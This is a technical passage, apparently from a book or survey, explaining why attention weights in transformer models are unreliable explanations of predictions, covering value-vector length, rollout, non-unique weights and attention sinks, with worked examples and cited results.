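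Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the lengths of the vectors they multiply in BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT adds a classification token at the start of its input and a separator token after each segment. These tokens, along with full stops and commas, received very large attention weights, but their contributions were generally small because their vectors were short. Researchers call such tokens attention sinks.

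For the separator, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. A rank correlation compares two orderings and ranges from −1, when they are opposite, to 1, when they are identical. So the more weight the separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for full stops and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. An appendix describes these figures as correlations between the weight and the whole contribution, but this is probably a mistake, because the contribution includes the weight as a factor and the two would normally rise together for ordinary words.

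Weights are a better guide to contributions among ordinary words. In an average head, vector lengths typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times the mean, so a word with twice the weight of another would usually contribute more. Lengths vary much more in some heads, and in the most variable one the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest.

Rarer words tend to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, but rarity had a correlation of only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of common words mainly by shortening their vectors, which a map of the weights cannot show.

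Taking vector length into account also improves the oldest use of attention maps, which is to match words in a translation. Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English translation models and compared the matches with alignments made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent when matching by weight and 25.0 per cent when matching by contribution. An established alignment program had an error rate of 28.4 per cent. These figures pair each German word with the English word that the model had just received as input. When the researchers instead used the English word that the model was about to produce, the error rates in the best layers were 47.7 per cent for weights and 41.4 per cent for contributions. The layer with the largest contributions had an error rate of 83.0 per cent in this setting, so the size of a contribution doesn't show what the layer is contributing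 to. Agreement with human alignments is also a test of plausibility, because the translation may not have depended on the words that people would match.

A more basic limitation of length is that it ignores direction. In the earlier review, "a truly dull film", "truly" and "film" both had a weight of 0.10, and their contributions had lengths of about 0.1 and 0.2. But the last layer used only the first entry of each word's vector, which was 0 for "truly" and 1 for "film". So "truly" had no effect on the classification, and "film" pushed it towards positive, although the model classified the review as negative.

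### Words that count against the prediction

The word with the most weight can also count against the prediction. Suppose a review contains the words "good" and "garbage", with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. In the entry that decides the prediction, their values are 1 and −5. The total is 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8, so the prediction is negative even though "good" has the larger weight. If we delete "good", "garbage" gets all the weight, the total falls to −5, and the model becomes more confident in its prediction.

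Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, turned this into a test. Take the token x* with the largest score in an explanation, remove it, and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction ŷ:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

If the explanation gives a token a positive score, removing that token should reduce the model's confidence, making ΔC positive. If confidence rises instead, the score has the wrong sign, which Liu and colleagues call a violation. Attention weights are always positive, so any rise in confidence after removing the most attended token is a violation. Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing a token: deleting it, setting its attention weight to zero, and replacing it with a neutral placeholder.

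The tests covered nine datasets, including reviews, news articles and questions about images. Most of the models were simple ones with a single attention layer, and two were transformers. One of the explanations tested was the attention weight multiplied by its gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. In the earlier example, this gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for "good" and 0.3 × −5 = −1.5 for "garbage", so it recovers both the direction and the size of each word's effect.

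| Explanation | Violations in simpler attention models | Violations in transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Attention weight | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention weight × vector length | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Attention weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention weight × gradient, combined across layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

In the simpler models, attention weights did better than random scores but still got the direction wrong almost a third of the time. In the transformers, they were hardly better than random. Multiplying them by vector length helped only a little, as expected, because the result is never negative and so can't show direction.

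Liu and colleagues conclude that attention fails because it cannot represent negative effects. Their follow-up experiment suggests this is only part of the reason. On Yelp reviews, attention weights had a violation rate of 31 per cent. Multiplying them by only the sign of the gradient reduced it to 16 per cent. Multiplying by only the gradient's size, which leaves every score positive, reduced it to 15 per cent. So about half of the violations disappeared just because a different token was selected. Using both the sign and the size reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

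The test also counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small, so the high rates don't mean that the most attended token usually has a strong effect in the wrong direction. If removing a token has almost no effect, confidence may rise or fall more or less by chance, and the violation rate will be near 50 per cent. The 45.4 per cent rate for transformers could therefore mean that the most attended tokens often have little effect.

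The transformers' worse results may be partly due to their task. Both transformers answered questions about images, while most of the simpler models classified text. A simpler model that answered questions about images also had a violation rate of around 40 per cent with attention weights. But depth also seems to matter, because the violation rate increased for almost every explanation method when Liu and colleagues added more layers to text classifiers.

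For a small model, it is possible to write down exactly what attention leaves out. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, analyse a classifier with one layer of attention heads followed by a linear output layer. Let $e_t$ be the input vector of token t, $W_v$ and $W_k$ the matrices that turn it into a value $v_t$ and a key, w the output layer's weights, c the head's weighted average of the values, and d the number of entries in a key. With a single head, the gradient of the output f is

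$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W_v^\top w + \frac{w\cdot(v_t-c)}{\sqrt{d}}\;W_k^\top q\,\right]$$

A small change to a token affects the output through the token's value vector, which gives the first term in the brackets, and through its key, which changes the attention weights and gives the second term. The second term contains $v_t - c$, the same difference from the average that determines how training adjusts a score.

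The attention weight multiplies both terms of the gradient, so in this model a token with almost no weight has almost no gradient. This helps explain why attention weights and gradient sizes often correlate in models with one attention layer. But the weight cannot determine the direction of the effect. In the dot product of the gradient with the token's input vector, the first term becomes $\alpha_t\, w \cdot v_t$, which is negative whenever the value vector points away from $w$.

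Lopardo and colleagues derive a similar formula for LIME, a popular explanation method that removes random sets of words from a text many times. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which words are present, and the coefficient of each word serves as its importance. For a long text in which no word repeats, the coefficient with a single head is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\; w\cdot\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t}\, v_{h,t}\right)$$

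where h marks the placeholder that LIME puts in place of a removed word. Suppose the placeholder contributes nothing, and three words have weights of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.01. If $w \cdot v$ is 0 for the first word, −2 for the second and 4 for the third, their coefficients are 0, −0.09 and 0.06. The most attended word has no importance at all, because the output layer ignores its vector.

In a sentiment example from Lopardo and colleagues, "popular" gets the most attention, but neither LIME nor any of the gradient methods ranks it first. All the methods give "questionable" a high score, though only LIME and the gradient multiplied by the input mark it as negative.

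They conclude that LIME and gradients give more useful insights than attention weights alone. Their formula also shows a weakness in LIME, because a word's coefficient depends on the placeholder that replaces it as well as on the word itself. If the word and the placeholder would contribute equally, the coefficient is zero, even if the word matters a great deal compared with a different replacement. The formula also assumes that no token takes a dominant share of the attention as the text grows, which excludes the sharpest attention maps. Both results are for a single layer, where each position still contains only its own word.

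### Positions that contain other words

Deeper models mix information between positions. From the second layer on, for example, the vector at the position of "good" in "not good" may represent the negated phrase.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured this mixing in BERT. They computed how sensitive the vector at each position and layer was to each of the original input tokens, and expressed each token's sensitivity as a share of the total. If $e_j^l$ is the vector at position j after layer l, the share of input token i is

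$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l/\partial x_k \rVert}$$

After the first layer, the original token at a position accounted for a median of 30.6 per cent of the total contribution. Its share fell to 14.4 per cent after the sixth layer and 10.7 per cent after the twelfth. In the first three layers, the original token was always the largest contributor. In the last two, some other token contributed more at 30 per cent of positions.

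These figures may make the problem sound worse than it is. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so equal shares would have been less than 2 per cent, and a token's own share of 10.7 per cent is about six times that. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear transformation that recovered the original token from its vector in the last layer for 93 per cent of tokens. Most of the information that a position gathers also comes from nearby words, so a map may still highlight roughly the right part of a sentence.

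But a word can be recognisable in a vector without accounting for the vector's effect. A vector could contain enough information to identify "good" and still push the prediction towards negative because of the "not" before it. The shares are also limited because they measure sensitivity in every direction, including directions that later layers ignore.

Attention rollout is an attempt to correct for mixing by tracing the weights back to the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, treat each weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another. They also account for the residual connection, which adds each position's previous vector to the output of the attention heads. They do this by averaging the matrix of attention weights A with the identity matrix I, which represents a position keeping its own information. Rollout then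 multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

$$\hat A_l = \tfrac12 A_l + \tfrac12 I, \qquad R_l = \hat A_l\, R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Suppose a two-layer model with one head per layer receives three tokens: a classification token, "not" and "good". In the first layer, the position of "good" gives a weight of 0.8 to "not" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two positions attend only to themselves. After the attention matrix is averaged with the identity matrix, the position of "good" contains 0.4 of "not" and 0.6 of "good". In the second layer, the classification token gives a weight of 0.9 to the position of "good" and 0.1 to the position of "not", which the same averaging halves to 0.45 and 0.05. In the classification token, the share of "not" is therefore 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23, and the share of "good" is 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27.

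| Measure for the classification token | Classification token | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight in layer 2 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Attention rollout | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Attention flow | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The last row shows the results of a second method from the same paper. This method treats the weights as pipe capacities and calculates the greatest flow that could reach each word. On both measures the two words matter about equally, although in the second layer the weight on "good" is nine times the weight on the other word.

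Abnar and Zuidema tested these methods on a six-layer transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They measured importance by replacing each token with a placeholder and recording how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The average rank correlation with importance was 0.29 for weights in the last layer, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

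The uncorrected weights had a correlation of 0.69 in the first layer, almost as high as rollout's in the last layer, but −0.11 in the third. This fits the explanation that mixing lowers the correlation, since positions in the first layer have not yet exchanged information.

However, the improvement mostly disappeared when Abnar and Zuidema tried a smaller, pretrained version of BERT that classified the sentiment of film reviews. This time the scores' correlations with gradient importance were 0.09 for the last layer's weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. In the violation test by Liu and colleagues, rollout picked a token whose effect was in the wrong direction 43.4 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for attention weights.

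These poor results are understandable because rollout corrects only for mixing. It uses only the attention weights, so it ignores the length and direction of the vectors. It also averages over heads, ignores the layers between one attention step and the next, and assumes that every position keeps exactly half of its own information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal vectors change. Rollout also doesn't depend on which answer is being examined. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which applies it to images, points out that it gives the same scores whichever class the model favours, so it can't distinguish evidence for a defect from evidence against one.

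Rollout has done even worse in language models that generate text. In these models each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so early tokens collect more attention. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout needs an adjustment for this. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to such a model and tested how well it could find the passage that answers a question. Rollout had an average precision of 23.1 per cent, compared with 73.7 per cent for the paper's own method. This is weak evidence against rollout, because the comparison comes from the developers of a rival method and uses a type of model that rollout was not designed for.

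### Different weights with the same output

Suppose a head averages three tokens with values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an average of 2, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The middle token looks most important in the first case and least important in the second, but the rest of the network receives 2 in both. The average stays at 2 for any middle weight between 0 and 1, as long as the other two tokens share the remaining weight equally.

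Real value vectors have many entries, and the new weights must reproduce the average of every entry at once. Brunner and colleagues worked out when this is possible. Let n be the number of tokens and $d_v$ the number of entries in a value vector. A change in the n weights leaves the output the same if it satisfies one equation for each entry. It must also satisfy one further equation so that the weights still sum to one. A system with n unknowns and $d_v + 1$ equations of this kind has at least

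$$n - d_v - 1$$

independent directions in which the weights can change. In the three-token example this is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the direction is (1, −2, 1). BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so a text of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 directions. The new weights must not be negative, but the softmax makes every original weight greater than zero, so there is always room for at least a small change. Beyond 65 tokens, therefore, infinitely many sets of weights give the same output.

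If the attention is sharp, the weights may have very little room to change, because a weight close to zero can hardly fall any further. The argument proves that alternative weights exist, but they may look similar on an attention map.

Brunner and colleagues propose subtracting the component of the weights that has no effect on the output because it cancels out when multiplied by the value vectors. They call the remainder effective attention. In the three-token example, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers still give an output of 0.14 + 2 × 0.29 + 3 × 0.43, or 2 before rounding, but they no longer sum to one. In general, effective attention values can also be negative.

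Effective attention can differ considerably from ordinary attention. In BERT the two are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and the correlation between them falls as texts get longer. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared them on five language tasks. In one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, 27.9 per cent of the ordinary attention maps consisted mainly of vertical stripes, which usually indicate attention to separators, compared with 11.5 per cent of the effective attention maps. The share of maps showing broad attention between words in a sentence rose from 4.5 to 32.6 per cent. Punctuation also lost weight, but the classification token, one of the most heavily attended tokens in BERT, did not. This conflicts with the correction used by Kobayashi and colleagues, who had found that the classification token's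 contribution was small.

Removing everything that doesn't affect the output also removes the information about which weights the head used, because effective attention depends only on the value vectors and the head's output. In the three-token example, it gives the third token three times as much as the first, even though the two tokens have equal weights in both original sets. In the earlier review, "a dull boring film", "dull" and "boring" had the same value but weights of 0.993 and 0.007. Effective attention gives each of them about one half, as Shapley importance did. This is useful to a reader who wants to know what the verdict could have depended on, but not to one who wants to know how the information reached the output.

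That difference matters for the argument from non-uniqueness. If we set the middle token's value to zero and keep the weights, the output drops from 2 to 0.8 with the first set of weights but only to 1.6 with the second. The two sets therefore describe different routes through the head, and the head used only one of them. The existence of alternatives doesn't make the actual weights a false record of that step, but later layers receive only the output, so they cannot respond to the difference.

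Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*: the model may be unable to produce the alternative weights. A head computes its weights from queries and keys, which limits the possible combinations of weights. If each key has 64 entries, the table of scores for a text has rank at most 64, meaning that every row is a combination of at most 64 basic rows. Brunner and colleagues did not include this constraint in their proof.

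Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a small transformer on film reviews. They then took a sample of reviews with 66 to 128 tokens and, for each review, constructed 1,000 alternative sets of attention weights that left the output unchanged. Each set required a table of scores with a rank above 64, so the head could not have produced any of them.

This exposes a gap in the proof, but it doesn't establish that the weights are unique. A randomly constructed table almost never has a low rank, just as three random points almost never lie on a straight line. Random sampling would therefore miss the alternatives that a head could produce, even if there were infinitely many. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that such alternatives exist for scores before the softmax, and they conclude that the final weights are still prone to being non-unique. Other researchers have searched directly for cases where a trained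 model can reach very different weights and still make the same predictions.

They also propose making the problem less common by giving the transformer either shorter keys or value vectors with 512 entries. With the longer value vectors, the weights in their film-review model were unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. Neither change generally reduced accuracy across ten text classification datasets. With the usual 64-entry keys, the model with longer value vectors classified 87.7 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 80.3 per cent for the standard design. These models were small, with a single encoder layer, so the benefit may not carry over to large language models.

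Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, accept that ordinary attention weights are not unique but argue that a corrected version can explain predictions. Part of their case is that a transformer without attention would do no better than its remaining components. This is good evidence that attention matters to the model's performance, but it doesn't show that a token's weight measures its importance.

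Naim and Asher's correction, efficient attention, is similar to effective attention but keeps the sum of the weights at one. In the three-token example, it changes both sets of weights to one third for each token. Efficient attention can include negative weights, which make it harder to read than an ordinary attention map. Naim and Asher claim to prove that it never does, but if the values are 1, 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is approximately (0.82, 0.33, −0.15).

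Researchers tested efficient attention on four text classification datasets, using models with a single attention layer. When they replaced the original weights with the corrected ones, the predicted probabilities changed by only 0.02 to 0.03 on average, apparently because of rounding. When they made the efficient attention very different, the predictions changed noticeably more. They take this as evidence that efficient attention has a causal role, meaning that the prediction would have been different if the attention had been different.

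But for fixed value vectors, efficient attention changes exactly when the head's output changes. The experiment therefore confirms that the prediction depends on the head's output, which nobody disputes. It doesn't test whether the tokens with the highest efficient attention matter most, which would require removing tokens and comparing the effects.

Effective attention does not solve the other problems with attention weights. In a short text, where the weights are already unique, it is identical to ordinary attention, so a token with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 would still have a score of 0.8.

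## Why models attend heavily to tokens that carry little information

In many language models, the first token gets the most attention, whatever it is. It is often a marker that software adds to the start of every text, so it contains no information about the text that follows. Such tokens are called attention sinks. BERT's separators are also sinks, and they have large attention weights but short value vectors. Sinks are the clearest case of attention weights that serve the computation without measuring what the prediction depended on.

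### How a head can output almost nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when none of the tokens is relevant at the current position. If 100 tokens all score 0, each gets a weight of 0.01, and the head outputs the average of their value vectors. The weights are the same if they all score −10, so giving every token a low score doesn't reduce the head's output.

An attention head can produce almost no output by putting most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token scores 5 before the softmax and the other 99 score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, the first token's weight is 148/(148 + 99), or 0.60, and the others get about 0.004 each. If the first token's value vector is zero, the head outputs only 40 per cent of the average of the other tokens' value vectors. If the first token scores 10, its weight is 0.996, and the output shrinks to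 less than half a per cent of that average. An attention map would highlight the first token most strongly, even though its value vector adds nothing to the output.

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but they point in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, so the dot products are still large.

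Ordinary training can produce an attention sink. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's attention score is α g·(v − c), where α is the token's attention weight, v is its value vector, c is the head's output, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to c. If v is zero, this becomes −α g·c. When the head's output makes the prediction worse, g·c is positive, so gradient descent raises the token's score. In small models trained by Gu and colleagues, sinks appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps.

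The first token is convenient for this purpose because, in models that generate text, it is the only token that every position can attend to.

### How much attention sinks receive

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, measured attention in a language model with 15 billion parameters. The first token received 46.7 per cent of the attention on average across the model's layers, and 83 per cent in layer 21.

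Large models can have even stronger sinks. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads that put an average weight of more than 0.8 on the first token in three Llama 3.1 models. It was 46 per cent in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73 per cent in the one with 70 billion and 78 per cent in the one with 405 billion. The last figure is a share of heads, although the paper's introduction describes it as almost 80 per cent of the attention. It implies that at least 63 per cent of the attention went to the first token.

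The attention weight on the first token depends little on the content of the text. Gu and colleagues gave LLaMA3-8B both ordinary text and sequences of random tokens. The first token received an average weight above 0.3 in 99 per cent of heads with ordinary text and in 91 per cent with random tokens.

### Unimportant content, important function

Experiments that remove attention sinks show that they are useful. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. They wanted models to process very long texts without storing every token. They tested Llama-2-13B on a book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory at a time, and measured its perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 5 equally likely next tokens.

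| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The model almost completely failed without the first four tokens, but it worked nearly as well with line breaks in their place as with the original tokens. So it needed tokens in those positions, but their content was unimportant. Dropping the first tokens did less damage to some models. In a similar test, it raised Falcon-7B's perplexity only from 12.1 to 17.9.

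Removing an uninformative token can do so much harm because the softmax redistributes its weight among the other tokens. In the example with 100 tokens, deleting the first one increases each of the other weights from 0.004 to 0.01. The head then outputs the full average of the other vectors instead of 40 per cent of it, so later layers receive content that the sink had suppressed.

Such tests show that a trained model relies on its sink, but a model trained differently may not need the same token. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with and without a fixed marker at the start of each training sequence. Removing the marker from a model trained with it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which raises perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without the marker reached a loss of 2.70 by using whatever token came first as its sink.

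Individual sink heads may be expendable even if the sink token is not. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and proposes removing whole heads that attend mostly to the first token.

*Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a further exception in models that generate text by repeatedly refining all positions. These models lose little performance when researchers mask their main attention sinks.

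### How sinks limit mixing

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks help because deep models otherwise mix so much information between tokens that the tokens' vectors become hard to tell apart.

There is an upper limit on how much a small change to one token can affect another token's vector many layers later. To calculate it, multiply the attention weights along each path that information can take between the two positions, then add up the results. If a sink takes 90 per cent of the weight in every head, each remaining weight falls to a tenth of its former size, and a path that uses attention in two layers carries at most a hundredth as much. The derivation of this limit treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out how changing a token changes the weights themselves.

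To test the idea, they changed a single word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the model's vectors when they removed the marker at the start of the prompt. This evidence is limited, because removing a marker that the model relies on could also disrupt it in other ways. Their training experiments avoid this problem. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on sequences of 128 tokens and much more common in models trained on longer ones, where there are more tokens to mix.

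One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe. Otherwise it attends to the start marker, which acts as a sink. The start marker has the shortest value vector, so attending to it changes the current token's vector very little.

Sinks may also cancel unwanted content. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found that the value vectors of ordinary tokens in Llama-3.1-8B tend to point in similar directions, so many small weights can add up to a noticeable output. The first token's value vector tends to point slightly the other way. In the example with a sink weight of 0.60, suppose the other vectors average 1 in some entry. They contribute 0.40, which a sink value of −0.67 would cancel almost exactly. When they gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero, perplexity rose steadily, so a sink's small contribution can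 matter to the prediction.

### A task that requires a sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that a softmax model cannot perform a certain task accurately without a sink. In this task, each sequence contains a start marker, one trigger token and several other tokens with random content. The model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker when it reaches the trigger, and zero everywhere else.

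An input with a marker, an ordinary token z and a trigger t shows why. Suppose that at the position of z, the head gives z a weight of 0.4 and the marker contributes nothing. The correct output there is zero, so z's value vector must be close to zero. But the correct output at the trigger is (z + t)/2, which the head can't produce from a value vector that small. The head must instead keep information in z's value vector and give z almost no weight until the trigger appears, so the weight has to go to the marker.

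For a model with one attention layer, the theorem covers every position after the marker except the trigger. As the model's error approaches zero, the attention weight from these positions to the marker approaches one, with probability as close to one as desired. For a model with several attention layers, the theorem guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position.

The proof makes several assumptions:

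- The model consists only of attention, with one head per layer.
- The marker has no content, and every token has a label that identifies it as the marker, the trigger or an ordinary token.
- The content of the other tokens is random and varies continuously.
- The error is the largest one on any possible input, which is a stricter standard than the average error used in ordinary training.

Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the marker. It uses ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one, so all the weights can be zero when no trigger is present. In experiments with up to four layers and four heads per layer, softmax models developed sinks in some heads, while ReLU models developed none.

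The theorem doesn't prove that language models need sinks for ordinary text. But many real heads, like the apostrophe head in Gemma, do something similar to the task. The comparison with ReLU attention shows that the sum-to-one rule causes the sinks in this case.

### What happens when heads have an alternative

If sinks exist because they let heads output nothing, sinks should disappear when heads have another way to do it. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each head an extra learned key with a value vector fixed at zero. In 73 per cent of heads, this key received an average weight above 0.3, and the sink on the first token disappeared. When they instead fixed the extra value vector at a length of 20, only 1.5 per cent of heads gave the key that much weight, and sinks returned to the first token in 26 per cent of heads. The models predicted text about equally well in both cases.

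They also removed the requirement that attention weights sum to one, by applying a separate logistic function to each score. In models with 1 billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45 per cent to 2.5 per cent, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. When they kept the logistic function in smaller models but rescaled the weights to sum to one, sinks returned.

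A simpler change is to add a number to the total in the softmax:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{b} + \sum_m e^{s_m}}$$

The extra term acts like a token with a score of b and no value vector. If b is 0 and 100 tokens all score −10, their weights add up to only 0.0045. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b has a learned term like this, which takes 34 to 48 per cent of the weight. In the study's own 124-million-parameter models, such a term cut the first token's share to 0.5 per cent.

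Qiu and colleagues left the softmax alone and added a gate after it. The gate uses the vector at the current position to compute numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies the head's output by them. They compared several versions:

| Gate | Attention on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 6.03 |
| Separate for each head | 4.8% | 5.76 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% | 5.80 |
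| Applied to value vectors before averaging | 29.7% | 5.82 |
| Same for every input | 36.4% | 5.92 |
| Separate for each head, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 5.90 |

The most informative result is in the last row, where the gate can't go below 0.5 and so can't switch off a head. The sink remained almost as strong as before. The gate on value vectors also worked less well, probably because it depends on the token that supplies the vector and not on the position that receives it, so it can't switch off a head at one position while leaving it active at another.

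The most effective gate also improved predictions, so a capable model doesn't need a sink if it has another way to limit a head's output. However, gates don't always remove sinks. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* reports that two other kinds of gate left them in place. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) also failed to reproduce the effect in models with about one million parameters, where changing only the training objective removed almost all of the sink. Models this small are weak evidence about large ones, but the result suggests that the sum-to-one rule creates a sink only when the task gives heads a reason to be inactive.

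### Whether sinks carry information

Some recent studies argue that sinks do carry information. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) examines models that process video, sound and text. It describes the sink's value vector as a global signal, because nearly every position attends to the sink and so adds the same vector to its output.

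In one experiment, they set a single entry of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 65.8 to 61.3 per cent, and they conclude that the key contains meaningful information. But accuracy could also fall if the sink contained none, because the attention weight it loses must go to other tokens. Cunningham and Muça Cirone provide better evidence that the value vector matters, because they shrank that vector directly instead of moving attention away from it.

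Yoo and colleagues also removed heads one at a time. Removing a head with 78 per cent of its attention on the sink lowered the combined score on two tests by 3.9 points, while removing one with 76 per cent raised it by 1.4. A large weight on a sink therefore doesn't show whether the head is useful.

A global signal of this kind need not contain any information about the input. As Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) explain in *BOS Summary*, a start marker in a text-generating model can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same for every prompt. It can still shift the model's output in a useful direction. In image models without this restriction, a sink can gather information from the whole image. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes sinks that suppress a head's output from sinks that distribute a shared component to many tokens.

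Zhu and colleagues then let the start marker attend to the whole prompt in one layer, so that it contained information about the input. Average accuracy on four sets of questions about images rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. Yet the marker received less attention than before. It should have received more if attention weights measured how informative a token is.

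### Why deleting sinks from a map is not enough

A common remedy is to leave sinks out of the attention map and rescale the other weights to sum to one. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends filtering out language tags and punctuation, which act as sinks in the translation model it examines. Removing sinks makes the remaining pattern easier to see but hides whether the head was active.

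Suppose one head gives 0.97 of its weight to a sink, 0.02 to "dull" and 0.01 to the other words combined. A second head has no sink and gives 0.67 to "dull" and 0.33 to the other words. If we remove the sink and rescale the remaining weights, both heads give "dull" two-thirds of the weight. But if the sink's value vector is zero and the two heads have the same value vectors for the words, the first head's output is 3 per cent as large as the second's.

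Deleting a sink inside the model doesn't necessarily redirect attention to relevant tokens. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines ten models that answer questions about images. In seven of them, sinks took between a quarter and four-fifths of the attention within the image. Removing these sinks moved their share of the attention to a sink in the text.

Even for ordinary tokens, attention weights leave out the length and direction of the value vectors. To test how much this matters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked the non-sink tokens in four language models by attention weight and by three other measures. They then set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the models' predictions became. Attention weights were the worst of the four measures at identifying important tokens. Multiplying the weights by vector length helped,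 and taking direction into account helped more.

This test sets tokens' value vectors to zero, so it favours measures based on those vectors. But it should also suit attention weights better than deleting words from the text would, because zeroing a token's value vector doesn't change the weight each head assigned to that token.

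## Why attention maps look convincing

People usually accept attention maps as sensible explanations, partly because training often does direct attention to relevant words. But a map can look like an explanation even when training hasn't done this, because of the form of the weights an attention layer produces.

### What the format guarantees

Softmax weights are always positive and sum to one, so any attention map looks like a measure of how much each word mattered. The map requires no extra computation because the layer already computes the weights.

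Even random scores can produce a convincing map. Suppose someone replaces a model's attention scores for a ten-word review with rolls of a die:

| | the | plot | is | thin | but | the | acting | is | truly | wonderful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

"Plot" and "acting" get about three-quarters of the weight, so a reader might conclude that the model had identified the two things the reviewer was judging. If the weight had landed on "wonderful", the reader could say that the model had detected the praise, and if it had landed on "but", that it had detected the contrast. A reader could easily explain high weight on six of the ten words, all except the occurrences of "the" and "is".

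The format doesn't guarantee a sharp map, however. If the ten scores all lay between 0 and 0.1, every weight would be between 0.09 and 0.11. Attention layers usually start training in roughly this state, so a sharp map is a result of training, but it doesn't necessarily reflect importance.

Unlike leave-one-out, attention weights can't show that no single word was necessary or that a word counted against the prediction. In every attention map, some words get the largest shares, and readers tend to take those words as reasons for the prediction.

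In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) distinguish the words that people rely on, the words that the model relies on, and the attention weights. Readers can immediately see only the weights, but they also know which words they would have relied on themselves. When those words have high weights, readers easily assume that the model relied on them too.

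Attention maps also look convincing because the weights are part of the model, not something a separate program adds afterwards. For this reason, some researchers described attention as inherently interpretable. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that researchers should test this claim the same way they test explanations added later.

### What training adds

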